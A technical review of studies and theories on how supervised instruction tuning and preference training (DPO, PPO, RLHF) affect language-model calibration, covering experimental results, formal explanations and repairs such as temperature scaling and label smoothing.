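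This is clear evidence of overconfidence after supervised tuning alone, though on a task the models could not do. The researchers shuffled the options for each question, so a model that strongly favoured one position would also have scored near chance with high confidence. Dolly's errors may therefore partly reflect position bias, and its ECE could be much lower on questions it can answer.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, trained three newer base models on three instruction datasets. They report that calibration got significantly worse after supervised tuning. Without label smoothing, the repair that the paper proposes, the ECE on MMLU was:

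| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4 | 11.3 | 34.3 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 9.6 | 5.0 | 34.1 |
| OpenHermes | 7.1 | 3.8 | 35.3 |

Alpaca again gave the worst results for Mistral and Llama. OpenHermes gave the best, although it also consists of synthetic data, so model-written answers alone do not explain the harm. For Gemma, the choice of data made almost no difference, which suggests that something about the model or the training method mattered more. The paper also reports results on HellaSwag, but its figures for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca training, including accuracy, are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

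Comparing these numbers with base-model values from other papers is unreliable, because two studies of base Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU measured ECEs of 0.5 and 6.6. That difference is larger than the ECE of Llama 3 8B after training on the Tülu 3 mixture.

### Measuring the same model after each stage

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that went through DPO after the same kind of supervised training. The two fine-tuned versions come from Hugging Face's Zephyr project, which trained the supervised one for one epoch on about 200,000 conversations generated by ChatGPT. As in the team's other tests, the questions were open-ended, and the team measured confidence by how much a model's sampled answers agreed.

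The DPO version was markedly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were both better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this because cross-entropy is a proper loss and DPO's loss is not. The result is the best evidence that preference training can cause most of the loss of calibration, but it covers only one line of models and one preference method. It also doesn't show that supervised tuning is harmless to calibration with other data or more epochs.

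A line of models built on Llama 3.1 8B covers a longer sequence of training stages: supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked how often the version from each stage answered a factual question wrongly with at least 95% confidence. In their account, supervised tuning and preference training both contribute to these errors: supervised tuning concentrated the model's probability on fewer candidates for the first token of the answer, and preference training then widened the top-scoring token's lead, which pushed wrong answers into the range of extreme confidence.

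The measure has a weakness, however. Huang, Li and colleagues define confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so easy tokens can hide an uncertain one. Suppose a model gives a name a probability of 0.40. If the name is a single token and the whole answer, the confidence is 0.40. If the model puts the name in a ten-token sentence and gives each of the other nine tokens 0.99, the confidence becomes

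$$(0.40 \times 0.99^9)^{1/10} \approx 0.90$$

Training a model to answer in full sentences could therefore increase the number of confident errors even if the model's confidence in the facts does not rise. That number can also rise because the model gives more answers of every kind with high confidence, including correct ones.

The prompt matters as well. For three pairs of base and released instruct models, Huang, Li and colleagues counted confident errors with and without the chat template:

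| Model | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The paper concludes that changes to the weights cause most of the increase, but the share of the increase that remains without the template is 51% for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and only 15% for Llama. Comparisons between stages can therefore be misleading unless every checkpoint gets the same prompt.

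### Reward models that favour confident answers

Preference training may make models overconfident because the reward model gives higher rewards to answers that sound confident. Leng and colleagues tested this by adding a confidence score to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 in one and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, whether the answer was good or bad.

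In another test, they gave the better of two answers a low score and the worse one a high score. The reward models then picked the worse answer much more often. One of these models was Tülu 2 7B after DPO. A DPO model can serve as a reward model because the change in an answer's probability during training works as an implicit reward.

On CommonsenseQA, two supervised models stated a wider range of confidence scores than their preference-trained versions, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. Both preference-trained versions mostly stated high scores.

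Higher stated confidence did not always mean worse calibration. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO degraded calibration, but their results for Llama 3 8B do not support this. ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, which covered six datasets with and without step-by-step reasoning. The averages over the six datasets are:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy, direct | ECE, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, reasoning |
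|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 51.5% | 42.6 | 58.3% | 34.8 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 41.1 | 64.4% | 29.8 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 53.8% | 45.9 | 63.9% | 34.8 |

Ordinary PPO made the model more accurate, which reduced the gap between its high stated confidence and its accuracy. On mathematics problems with reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and ECE fell from 43.7 to 25.7.

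The last row is the better test of the reward model's effect. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no scores to favour. The last version used the same biased reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn prompts did ask for a score. ECE was higher than in the supervised model in 9 of 12 comparisons, even though accuracy rose on average. The scores also became less informative. On SciQ, the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 61% to 50%, no better than random.

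These results show that a biased reward model can teach a model to state high confidence. They don't explain why token probabilities become overconfident, because the Mistral comparison did not measure stated confidence scores. A preference for assertive wording might have a similar effect on token probabilities, but Leng and colleagues did not test that.

### Comparing the conflicting results

The studies differ in so many ways that the conflict could have several causes:

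| Study | Supervised data and epochs | Task and confidence measure | Effect of supervised tuning | Preference method and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Alpaca or OpenAssistant, 3 epochs | Text continuation and option letters, token probability | Worse, especially with Alpaca | PPO with LoRA, no further harm |
| Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues | Dolly's human-written data | Four options, token probability | Much worse | None |
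| Huang, Lu and Zeng | Alpaca, Tülu 3 or OpenHermes | Option letters, token probability | Worse, by an amount that varies with data and model | None |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | ChatGPT conversations, 1 epoch | Open answers, agreement among samples | Little harm | DPO, much worse |
| Huang, Li and colleagues | Supervised version of Llama 3.1 8B | Open answers, average token probability | Probability more concentrated | DPO, more confident errors |
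| Leng and colleagues | Existing supervised models | Multiple choice and open answers, stated confidence | Not measured | PPO and DPO, higher confidence but mixed ECE |

Answer format is one possible cause. Supervised tuning clearly harmed calibration in tests with listed options but did little harm on Nakkiran and colleagues' open questions. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) argue that multiple-choice probabilities mix uncertainty about which option is right with uncertainty about the form the answer should take. From small fine-tuning experiments, they conclude that confusing the two is one reason for overconfidence after post-training. Training that raises a model's confidence that it should answer with a letter could also make it overconfident about which letter is correct.

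Agreement among samples largely avoids this problem, because it counts answers by meaning. But the multiple-choice format can't explain all of the loss, since Zhu and colleagues also found worse calibration on ordinary text, which has no options. A direct test would measure the calibration of the same supervised checkpoint with both option letters and sampled answers.

Repeated epochs are another plausible cause. The supervised Mistral model was trained for one epoch, while Zhu and colleagues trained their models for three, and calibration usually got worse with each. When training repeats an example, the model can lower its loss by memorising the answer and giving it a probability close to 1, without learning how often such answers are right on new questions. OpenAssistant's early improvement on MMLU and later decline fit this explanation well. But Zhu and colleagues report no similar improvement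 after one epoch of full training on Alpaca, so the data must matter too.

Work on single-task fine-tuning also suggests that the number of epochs matters, but the effect differs between confidence measures. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) uses a score that is 1 when confidence ranks answers perfectly by quality and 0 when the ranking is no better than random. For average token probability on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.36 after one epoch and was 0.35 at the end of training. For some other confidence measures, it varied much more from epoch to epoch, by up to 0.29. The score measures ranking, not calibration, so a model could improve on it and still be overconfident.

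The effect of each stage also depends on how well calibrated the model already was. Reinforcement learning in Zhu and colleagues' experiment began with an overconfident model, whereas DPO in the Mistral line began with a fairly well-calibrated one, which had more room to get worse. This may explain why the two studies differ on which stage harms calibration.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found that supervised training instead improved the calibration of an overconfident model. They took Qwen3 4B Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it on the same data with three methods. Supervised training cut the average ECE over seven tasks from 16.3 to 3.4. DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method related to PPO) made the model's confidence less reliable.

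This is the fairest comparison of the methods because they all used the same data. But the training data covered all seven test tasks and included questions about whether an answer was correct. General instruction tuning rarely trains a model so directly to judge its own answers, so the experiment shows that supervised training can improve calibration under favourable conditions, but doesn't show that it normally does.

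The experiments show that both supervised tuning and preference training can harm calibration. Dolly and the runs by Zhu and colleagues became overconfident without any preference training, and the Mistral model became much worse calibrated during DPO. It is still unclear how much each stage contributes in a typical released model, but this probably depends on how varied the supervised data are, how often they repeat and how much preference training changes the model.

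### Models trained on task collections

Nearly all the models above were trained mainly on assistant data. Task collections might harm calibration less, since they contain many labelled examples of each task. The Flan examples in the Tülu 3 mixture are unlikely to be the reason that it did better than Alpaca, because OpenHermes gave even lower ECEs for Mistral and Llama on MMLU.

Flan-T5 should be a good model for testing whether supervised tuning alone lowers calibration, because Google released it after supervised tuning on a task collection, without preference training. But there is little evidence, and most of it compares Flan-T5 models with one another instead of with their base models. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found that calibration improved steadily with the size of the Flan-T5 model.

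*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (2023) reports that Flan-T5 XL, with 3 billion parameters, had a higher ECE than the smaller Flan-T5 Large on two sentiment datasets that the models may have seen during instruction tuning. It had a lower ECE on two datasets that were new to both models, one on hate speech and one on political manifestos. The larger model may have memorised more of its training answers and become too confident on familiar tasks, but two model sizes and four datasets are too few to confirm this.

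*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) tests Flan-T5 on data from its own instruction tuning. The model's token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 89% of the time. This ranking is good, but it doesn't measure calibration, because the probabilities could all be too high and still give the same figure. Stated confidence doesn't help measure it either, since *Thermometer* (2024) reports that Flan-T5 XL often failed to give a confidence level when asked.

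Comparable before-and-after results for T0, Flan-PaLM and OPT-IML are hard to find. Comparing Flan-T5 with its base model would also be problematic, because untuned T5 often fails to give a valid answer, so its probabilities are a poor measure of the knowledge it encodes. A better experiment would train a base model such as Mistral 7B on Flan 2022 alone and measure its calibration on training tasks and held-out tasks after each epoch.

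## Theories of why instruction tuning can make a model overconfident

The training runs show that calibration can fall during supervised tuning or preference training, but not why. Theories of why it falls start from the puzzling fact that base models are often well calibrated on questions they answer directly, although nobody trained them to report their confidence.

### Why base models are calibrated

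Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration as a by-product of lowering the loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 on a group of questions but is right on only 70% of them. It could reduce its loss by lowering that probability whenever it is 0.95. If no such adjustment would reduce the loss, the model must already be calibrated.

To make this precise, let $c(x)$ be the model's confidence in its top answer to question $x$, summed over all the ways of wording that answer. An adjustment rule $\tau$ sets how much to raise or lower the top answer at each level of confidence. It changes the probability of a text $z$ to

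$$p_\tau(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c(x))\, t(z)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $t(z)$ is 1 if $z$ expresses the top answer and 0 otherwise, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no rule $\tau$ lowers its expected cross-entropy on those questions.

The slope of the loss shows why. If $a$ is 1 when the top answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, applying a tiny fraction of the rule changes the expected loss at the rate

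$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\tau(c)\,(c - a)\,]$$

When confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.70, $c - a$ averages 0.25, so a negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. If accuracy equals confidence at every confidence level, the slope is zero for every rule. Because the loss is convex in the size of the adjustment, no adjustment of any size can lower it when the slope is zero.

To conclude from the theorem that a real model is calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is fairly weak, because it doesn't require training to find the best possible model. Earlier theoretical work proved a similar result for simpler cases, but nobody has proved the assumption for language models.

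An adjustment is easy only if the model can predict early on which answer it is likely to give. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, the model has to change the probability of the first token of its response, which may be "The" or "It". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network is enough to make this adjustment if the model can already predict how likely each partial answer is to end in "Paris". This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a hard mathematics problem, where the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. Base models were indeed miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step.

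To test this link directly, the team trained small LoRA additions to five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the distribution of each model's own final answers from the question alone. The test used school mathematics problems and three styles of answer. Where the prediction was more accurate, the underlying model was better calibrated. This supports the theory, but much of the contrast could come from the difference between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning, which may affect calibration for other reasons.

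### How the training signal changes the best confidence

One kind of training can push a model towards calibration while another pushes the same model towards overconfidence. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model's top answer is right 70% of the time, but the model can't tell which questions are the exceptions. If it gives its top answer probability $q$, its expected cross-entropy on new questions is $-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. If it has memorised the answer to a training question, it can give that answer probability $q$ every time, and the loss is $-\log q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct sample and 0 for each wrong one, the average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$.

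| Confidence $q$ | Loss on new questions | Loss on memorised questions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.357 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.639 | 0.223 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.935 | 0.051 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0 | 0.70 |

Only the loss on new questions is lowest at a confidence of 0.70. The loss on memorised questions falls towards zero as confidence approaches 1, and the reward is highest when the model always gives its top answer.

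Supervised instruction tuning also uses cross-entropy, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to preserve calibration, as it largely did in their Mistral comparison. The harm found in other supervised runs is consistent with their theorem, which applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the tuning data consist of easy questions on which the model's top answer is right 95% of the time. A confidence of 95% gives the lowest possible loss on those questions. If the model keeps that confidence on harder questions, where it is right 70% of the time, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

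Base models face the same limit in principle, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data are so large and varied that a base model behaves as if it had trained on ordinary test questions. They expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. An instruction dataset is much narrower than a pretraining corpus, so exceptions should be more common after tuning.

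Even within the training data, a low average loss guarantees calibration on each task only if the model can tell the tasks apart. A model could assign 0.80 confidence to its answers on two equally common kinds of question, be right on 90% of one and 70% of the other, and still look calibrated overall. The templates in a task collection usually make the task clear, so a model trained on the collection should be well calibrated on new examples of its training tasks, as long as it doesn't memorise the training examples.

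### Overfitting to single answers

Instruction datasets usually give one answer to each request. If the dataset is small and training repeats it, the model can memorise these answers, and the training incentive then changes from the one in the table's second column to the one in its third.

Nakkiran and colleagues report that some image classifiers are also severely overconfident. Developers often keep training a classifier after its loss on test images starts to rise, because its error rate is still falling. With language models, they usually stop before the loss on held-out text rises. Developers of an instruction-tuned model could produce overconfidence in the same way as developers of image classifiers if they choose a checkpoint by the quality of its answers rather than by its loss.

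If overfitting causes the overconfidence, calibration should get worse with more epochs and fewer examples. In the runs by Zhu and colleagues, it usually worsened with each epoch. The experiments by He, Ding and colleagues are also consistent with overfitting, since the loss on unseen tasks was lowest after at most 800 examples and higher with further training. The increase may come partly from worse calibration, but it could also come from changes in wording or a poorer ranking of the answers.

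Memorising an answer explains high confidence only on that training question. Explaining overconfidence on new questions requires assuming that training also raises confidence in general, for example by making all of the model's preferences between tokens more extreme. The small transformers trained on urns show another way memorisation could cause this overconfidence, since those that had memorised their training tasks applied the memorised probabilities to new urns too.

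The results for Gemma 2 2B are harder to explain by overfitting, since its ECE was almost the same after tuning on Alpaca as after tuning on the far larger Tülu 3 mixture. A better test would be to measure calibration and held-out loss at every checkpoint. If overfitting is responsible, calibration on new questions of the same kind should start to worsen at about the point where held-out loss starts to rise.

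### A shift between tuning data and test questions

A model can also be overconfident without having memorised anything, if the test questions differ from its tuning data. In their work on label smoothing, Huang, Lu and Zeng treat instruction tuning as a problem of this kind and use a bound from earlier theoretical work to explain the harm. The bound concerns the average squared distance $E$ between a model's probabilities and those of an ideal, calibrated model:

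$$E_{\text{test}} \;\le\; E_{\text{tuning}} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)} + \Delta + \text{a sampling term}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features the model uses to represent an input, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of those features in the tuning data, with each rescaled to variance 1. Its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, is low when some features are nearly redundant. The term $\Delta$ is the combined error of the best single model for both kinds of data. The sampling term shrinks as the number of examples grows.

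With two features, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation. The middle term of the bound is 2 if the features are uncorrelated and 20 if their correlation is 0.9. Huang, Lu and Zeng combine the bound with earlier findings that fine-tuning makes a model's features less diverse, and conclude that instruction tuning can harm calibration.

The bound depends on strong assumptions:

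- The output is a sum of functions that each depend on only one feature, from a class of limited complexity.
- Each feature taken alone has the same distribution in the tuning and test data.
- Every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution.
- The smallest singular value is above zero.

A language model's output is not such a sum, because its last step, the softmax, makes every probability depend on all the features together. It is also unlikely that every feature has the same distribution in chatbot conversations as in exam questions.

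A bigger problem is that the bound is too loose to explain anything by itself. Because each feature has a variance of 1, $\sigma_{\min}$ can't be greater than 1, and the middle term is at least $d$. For a model with 4,096 features, such as LLaMA 7B, the bound is above 4,096. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2, so the inequality would hold whatever tuning did to the features. The bound also limits only the size of the error, so it doesn't explain why a model would become overconfident rather than underconfident.

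The general idea of a shift has better support than this bound. For their study of calibration across languages, Huang and colleagues also trained base models themselves, using only supervised tuning on data in widely used languages. They then tested the models on GlobalMMLU and on MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question. The averages without label smoothing were:

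| Model and tuning data | GlobalMMLU, accuracy | GlobalMMLU, ECE | MMLU-ProX, accuracy | MMLU-ProX, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 32.6% | 5.1 | 13.7% | 4.0 |
| with OpenHermes | 37.2% | 31.7 | 25.3% | 17.1 |
| with Tülu 3 | 35.9% | 18.5 | 22.3% | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 35.4% | 4.1 | 23.8% | 15.0 |
| with OpenHermes | 37.2% | 5.3 | 27.5% | 13.2 |
| with Tülu 3 | 39.1% | 6.6 | 31.2% | 12.9 |
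| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 43.1% | 2.3 | 19.2% | 14.3 |
| with OpenHermes | 43.9% | 7.1 | 25.9% | 15.9 |
| with Tülu 3 | 44.0% | 7.3 | 29.6% | 16.3 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 10 of 12 comparisons. In Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed about the same, as one would expect if a model learned to be confident on familiar material and stayed confident on unfamiliar material. The exception was Mistral on MMLU-ProX, where accuracy rose and ECE fell with both datasets. ECE also rose only slightly for Mistral on GlobalMMLU, so unfamiliar languages don't always cause serious overconfidence.

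These results can't distinguish a shift from a general rise in confidence, because no matching test used questions like those in the tuning data. The experiment by Xie and colleagues comes closer to separating the two and supports a shift, since calibration improved when the supervised training covered all the test tasks. The results for Flan-T5 XL are more consistent with overfitting, since its ECE was higher than a smaller model's only on familiar datasets.

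### Imitating authors who know more than the model

Even a model that predicts its training text perfectly may learn to sound too certain. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* attributes this to a difference in knowledge between the model and the people it imitates. Supervised instruction tuning is a form of behaviour cloning, which means training a model to reproduce what experts did.

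Suppose doctors who have seen a patient's X-ray write which wrist is broken, and a model trains on their reports without the X-rays. The reports never express doubt about the wrist, so the model learns to name one without expressing doubt either. Where $h$ is what the author knew and $x$ is the text, the model learns

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\, P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then writing as if the guess were known to be true. The post also predicts that a model that knows more than the author should appear too uncertain, for example by asking for information it doesn't need. The same difference can arise when the model and the author have identical information but one is better at calculating with it.

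*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal formal example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew. When the model has to choose for itself, it correctly gives each box a probability of one half. But once it has chosen, it predicts the prize with certainty, because every choice in the records led to the prize.

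Ortega and colleagues trace the error to treating a choice the model made as if the expert had made it. An expert's choice $a$ is evidence of where the prize is, but the model's own choice is not. In the notation of causal inference, where $do(a)$ means that someone set $a$ without knowing where the prize was,

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

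A model trained only on the records can't learn the second probability from them, because they contain no uninformed choices.

In this example, researchers would measure a confidence of about 0.5, which is correct, if they read the probability of the first choice or sampled the model 50 times and counted how often it opened each box. Only the confidence that the model expresses after choosing is wrong. Imitation could therefore explain assertive wording and high stated confidence, but it doesn't by itself explain why the probabilities of option letters became too high in most tests of supervised tuning.

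The rise in stated confidence that Proskurina and colleagues found fits this account, although their models had been through all of post-training, not just instruction tuning. A stronger test would vary the gap between the model's knowledge and that of the people who write its training answers, while keeping the style of the answers the same. Experiments that fine-tune a model on facts new to it come close to this. The prediction of underconfidence would also be worth testing in fields where a strong model's knowledge exceeds that of the people who write its training answers.

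### Treating generated text as evidence

In pretraining, a model is trained on text by people who often have knowledge the model lacks. If a physicist writes that a method is the state of the art, the model can lower its loss by treating the method as important and predicting that the physicist will continue to do so. When the model generates such a sentence itself, the claim may be made up, but the model still continues as if the method were important.

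The forum post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* argues that instruction tuning makes this problem worse by training the model to write like an ideal expert, whose earlier statements are especially good evidence and who rarely has to retract anything. Training a model to say "I don't know" is also harder than training it to give correct answers, because the person writing the example needs to know what the model knows as well as what is true. The post presents this as one of several reasons for overconfidence.

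*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. A model that can't identify a paper's author outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The name is now in its context, so the model generates further text as though Maxwell were the author, including text that defends the guess.

Some evidence suggests that models do this. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) prompted Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, to reason and answer, then to do so again with its earlier response still in the context. After one round, the probability of the answer was close to 1, but accuracy had not improved. In a separate analysis of wrong answers, the model was more confident when its reasoning had mentioned the answer more often. This correlation is weaker evidence, because a model may repeat an answer more often when it is already confident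 in it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared a model's confidence in the same answer when it appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation and when it appeared in the user's turn. On MMLU, the average confidence of six released instruct models was higher for answers in their own turn, by 15.8 points when measured with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model takes having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in it. The forum post's explanation, that the model treats the assistant's turn as the words of an expert, would also account for this result.

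The post's main claim is that instruction tuning strengthens the effect, but these experiments don't measure that. Testing it would require giving a base model the same reasoning or answers with and without a sign that it had written them, then repeating the test after supervised tuning.

The explanation based on generated text applies best to long answers, stated confidence and conversations with several turns. It can't explain the decline in calibration on multiple-choice tests where researchers read the probabilities of the letters before the model has generated anything. Generated text also has little effect on agreement among direct answers, since a guess in one sample isn't in the context of the next.

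Douglas and colleagues prove, for simple decision problems, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes this kind of error, and they confirm the improvement by training small transformers on toy games. They suggest that RLHF may help in the same way, yet released models that have been through reinforcement learning are often overconfident. The two findings can both be true because the proof concerns whether a model learns to choose actions that succeed, and a model can get better at this while its probabilities grow more extreme.

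### Reward maximisation and preference collapse

The accounts above concern what a model learns from text, whereas preference training works through rewards.

*behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that reinforcement learning should improve calibration, since an agent that is too confident or too cautious gets less reward. This is compatible with the table above, where reward was highest at certainty, because a model can judge its chance of being right accurately and still put all its probability on one answer. If a model can ask for help or decline to answer, and a wrong answer gets less reward than declining, it needs a good estimate of its chance of being right to decide whether to answer. But it still has no reason to choose between the actions at random. When it should answer, it gets the most reward by always giving its best answer, so the probability of that answer goes to 1 even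 if the decision to answer was well judged.

The benefit also disappears if declining to answer scores no better than answering wrongly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites the finding that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so developers who train for high scores on such tests encourage guessing.

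RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which limits the effect. The best solution to the RLHF objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the two-answer example, the top answer has an average reward of 0.7 and the other has 0.3. If the reference model starts with a calibrated confidence of 0.70 in the top answer, the confidence that maximises the penalised reward is 0.78 when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1 and 0.99 when it is 0.1. In both cases, the penalty keeps the model from becoming completely certain but still leaves it overconfident.

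Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Without a penalty, a 51% preference for one answer is enough to make the model choose it every time. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the human preference odds. If both are 70 to 30, the result is about 84 to 16. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the model almost never chooses the less popular answer.

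Their experiments with Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B suggest that the reference model can be a large part of the problem. Given two answers to the same prompt, the reference model often gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. They suspect that length is responsible, because an answer's probability shrinks with every additional token. The Llama model stayed very close to its reference after RLHF with $\beta = 1$, so most of the imbalance must have existed before RLHF. But differences in length can't explain overconfidence on multiple-choice tests where each answer is a single letter.

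In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of preference collapse to multiple-choice tests. They argue that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers teaches a model to put nearly all its probability on one answer, and that it then does the same when choosing between A, B, C and D, whether or not its choice is right. DPO could easily produce this tendency. If each pair has only one recorded winner, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, much as the loss on memorised questions does. The loss would be lowest at a finite gap if several people judged the same pair and disagreed.

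Three models trained with DPO (a Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Mistral 7B) had ECEs between 15.6 and 20.1 on a mixture of multiple-choice questions. The paper calls poor calibration after preference training universal, but the models were chosen partly because they were poorly calibrated, and the paper also reports that Meta's own instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated. The results therefore show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or whether collapse on pairs of long answers causes overconfidence about answer letters. Testing for that cause would require varying how one-sided the preference data are and measuring both effects.

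Two results fit preference collapse well. Calibration worsened sharply with DPO in the Mistral comparison, and Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature largely repaired calibration after RLHF. In the 70-to-30 example, RLHF squares the odds and a temperature of 2 takes their square root, which restores the original 0.70. Kadavath and colleagues' result also suggests that their models' preferences had become exaggerated without collapsing completely, because a temperature can't recover the original odds once the less likely answer has a probability of zero.

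Other results are difficult to explain this way. Dolly was overconfident without any preference training, and the PPO stage in the runs by Zhu and colleagues did not make calibration significantly worse. Released instruct models were also underconfident on school mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. A strong tendency to settle on one answer should have made their samples agree more often.

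## Experiments that try to restore calibration

Researchers have tried to restore calibration by rescaling a model's probabilities, changing the training loss, rewording the question about confidence and retraining the model. The results also help show what went wrong. For example, if one adjustment works on every task, post-training must have exaggerated confidence by a similar amount on all of them. ECE values are again in percentage points.

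### Temperature scaling

Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the calibration of their RLHF models with a single temperature $T$, which lowers confidence without changing the top answer. This method divides the model's logits, the scores it turns into probabilities, by $T$. Researchers usually choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on questions with known answers.

Suppose a model always gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 on questions with two options, or odds of 19 to 1. On one test it is right 75% of the time, so the odds should be 3 to 1, and the best temperature is $\log 19 / \log 3 \approx 2.68$. On a second test the model is just as confident but right 90% of the time, so the best temperature is $\log 19 / \log 9 \approx 1.34$. Using 2.68 on the second test would lower its confidence to 0.75, making it underconfident by 15 points.

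Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature to general instructions with answers by GPT-4, then tested it on other tasks. They compared it with an added network layer that predicts a separate temperature for every token. The ECE values for Llama 2 7B Chat were:

| Test | No repair | One temperature | A temperature for each token |
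|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.8 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| TriviaQA | 22.1 | 18.7 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.7 | 49.2 | 19.7 |

The single temperature barely helped. Most tokens in a long answer are ordinary words, so a temperature that suits the whole answer may do little for the few tokens that state facts. Kadavath and colleagues had applied their temperature only to answer options. The result also varied by model. For Llama 2 13B Chat, one temperature cut the ECE on TriviaQA from 15.0 to 6.5.

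The last column overstates the benefit of separate temperatures, because the added layer was also trained with a different loss, which pushed the model towards equal probabilities wherever its top token was wrong. With two other losses, the same design had ECEs of 14.9 and 22.6 on MMLU.

Another option is to set the temperature separately for each task. *Thermometer* trains a small network on labelled data from many tasks to predict a suitable temperature for each one. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) refits its settings for every model and dataset, and justifies this as standard practice. If temperatures have to change from task to task, post-training has not simply sharpened all probabilities by the same factor. That is more consistent with a shift between training and test questions than with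 preference collapse alone.

### Label smoothing

Temperature scaling corrects a finished model, whereas label smoothing changes the targets during instruction tuning. With $K$ classes, a right answer $y$ and a smoothing rate $\beta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \frac{\beta}{K}\Big]\log p_k$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. With four classes and a rate of 0.1, the target is 0.925 for the right answer and 0.025 for each of the others. Even on a memorised question, the loss is then lowest at a confidence of 0.925 instead of 1. The cost is that the loss is no longer proper. If one option is right 70% of the time and the other three share the remaining 30%, the best prediction for that option is no longer 0.70 but $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.025 = 0.655$.

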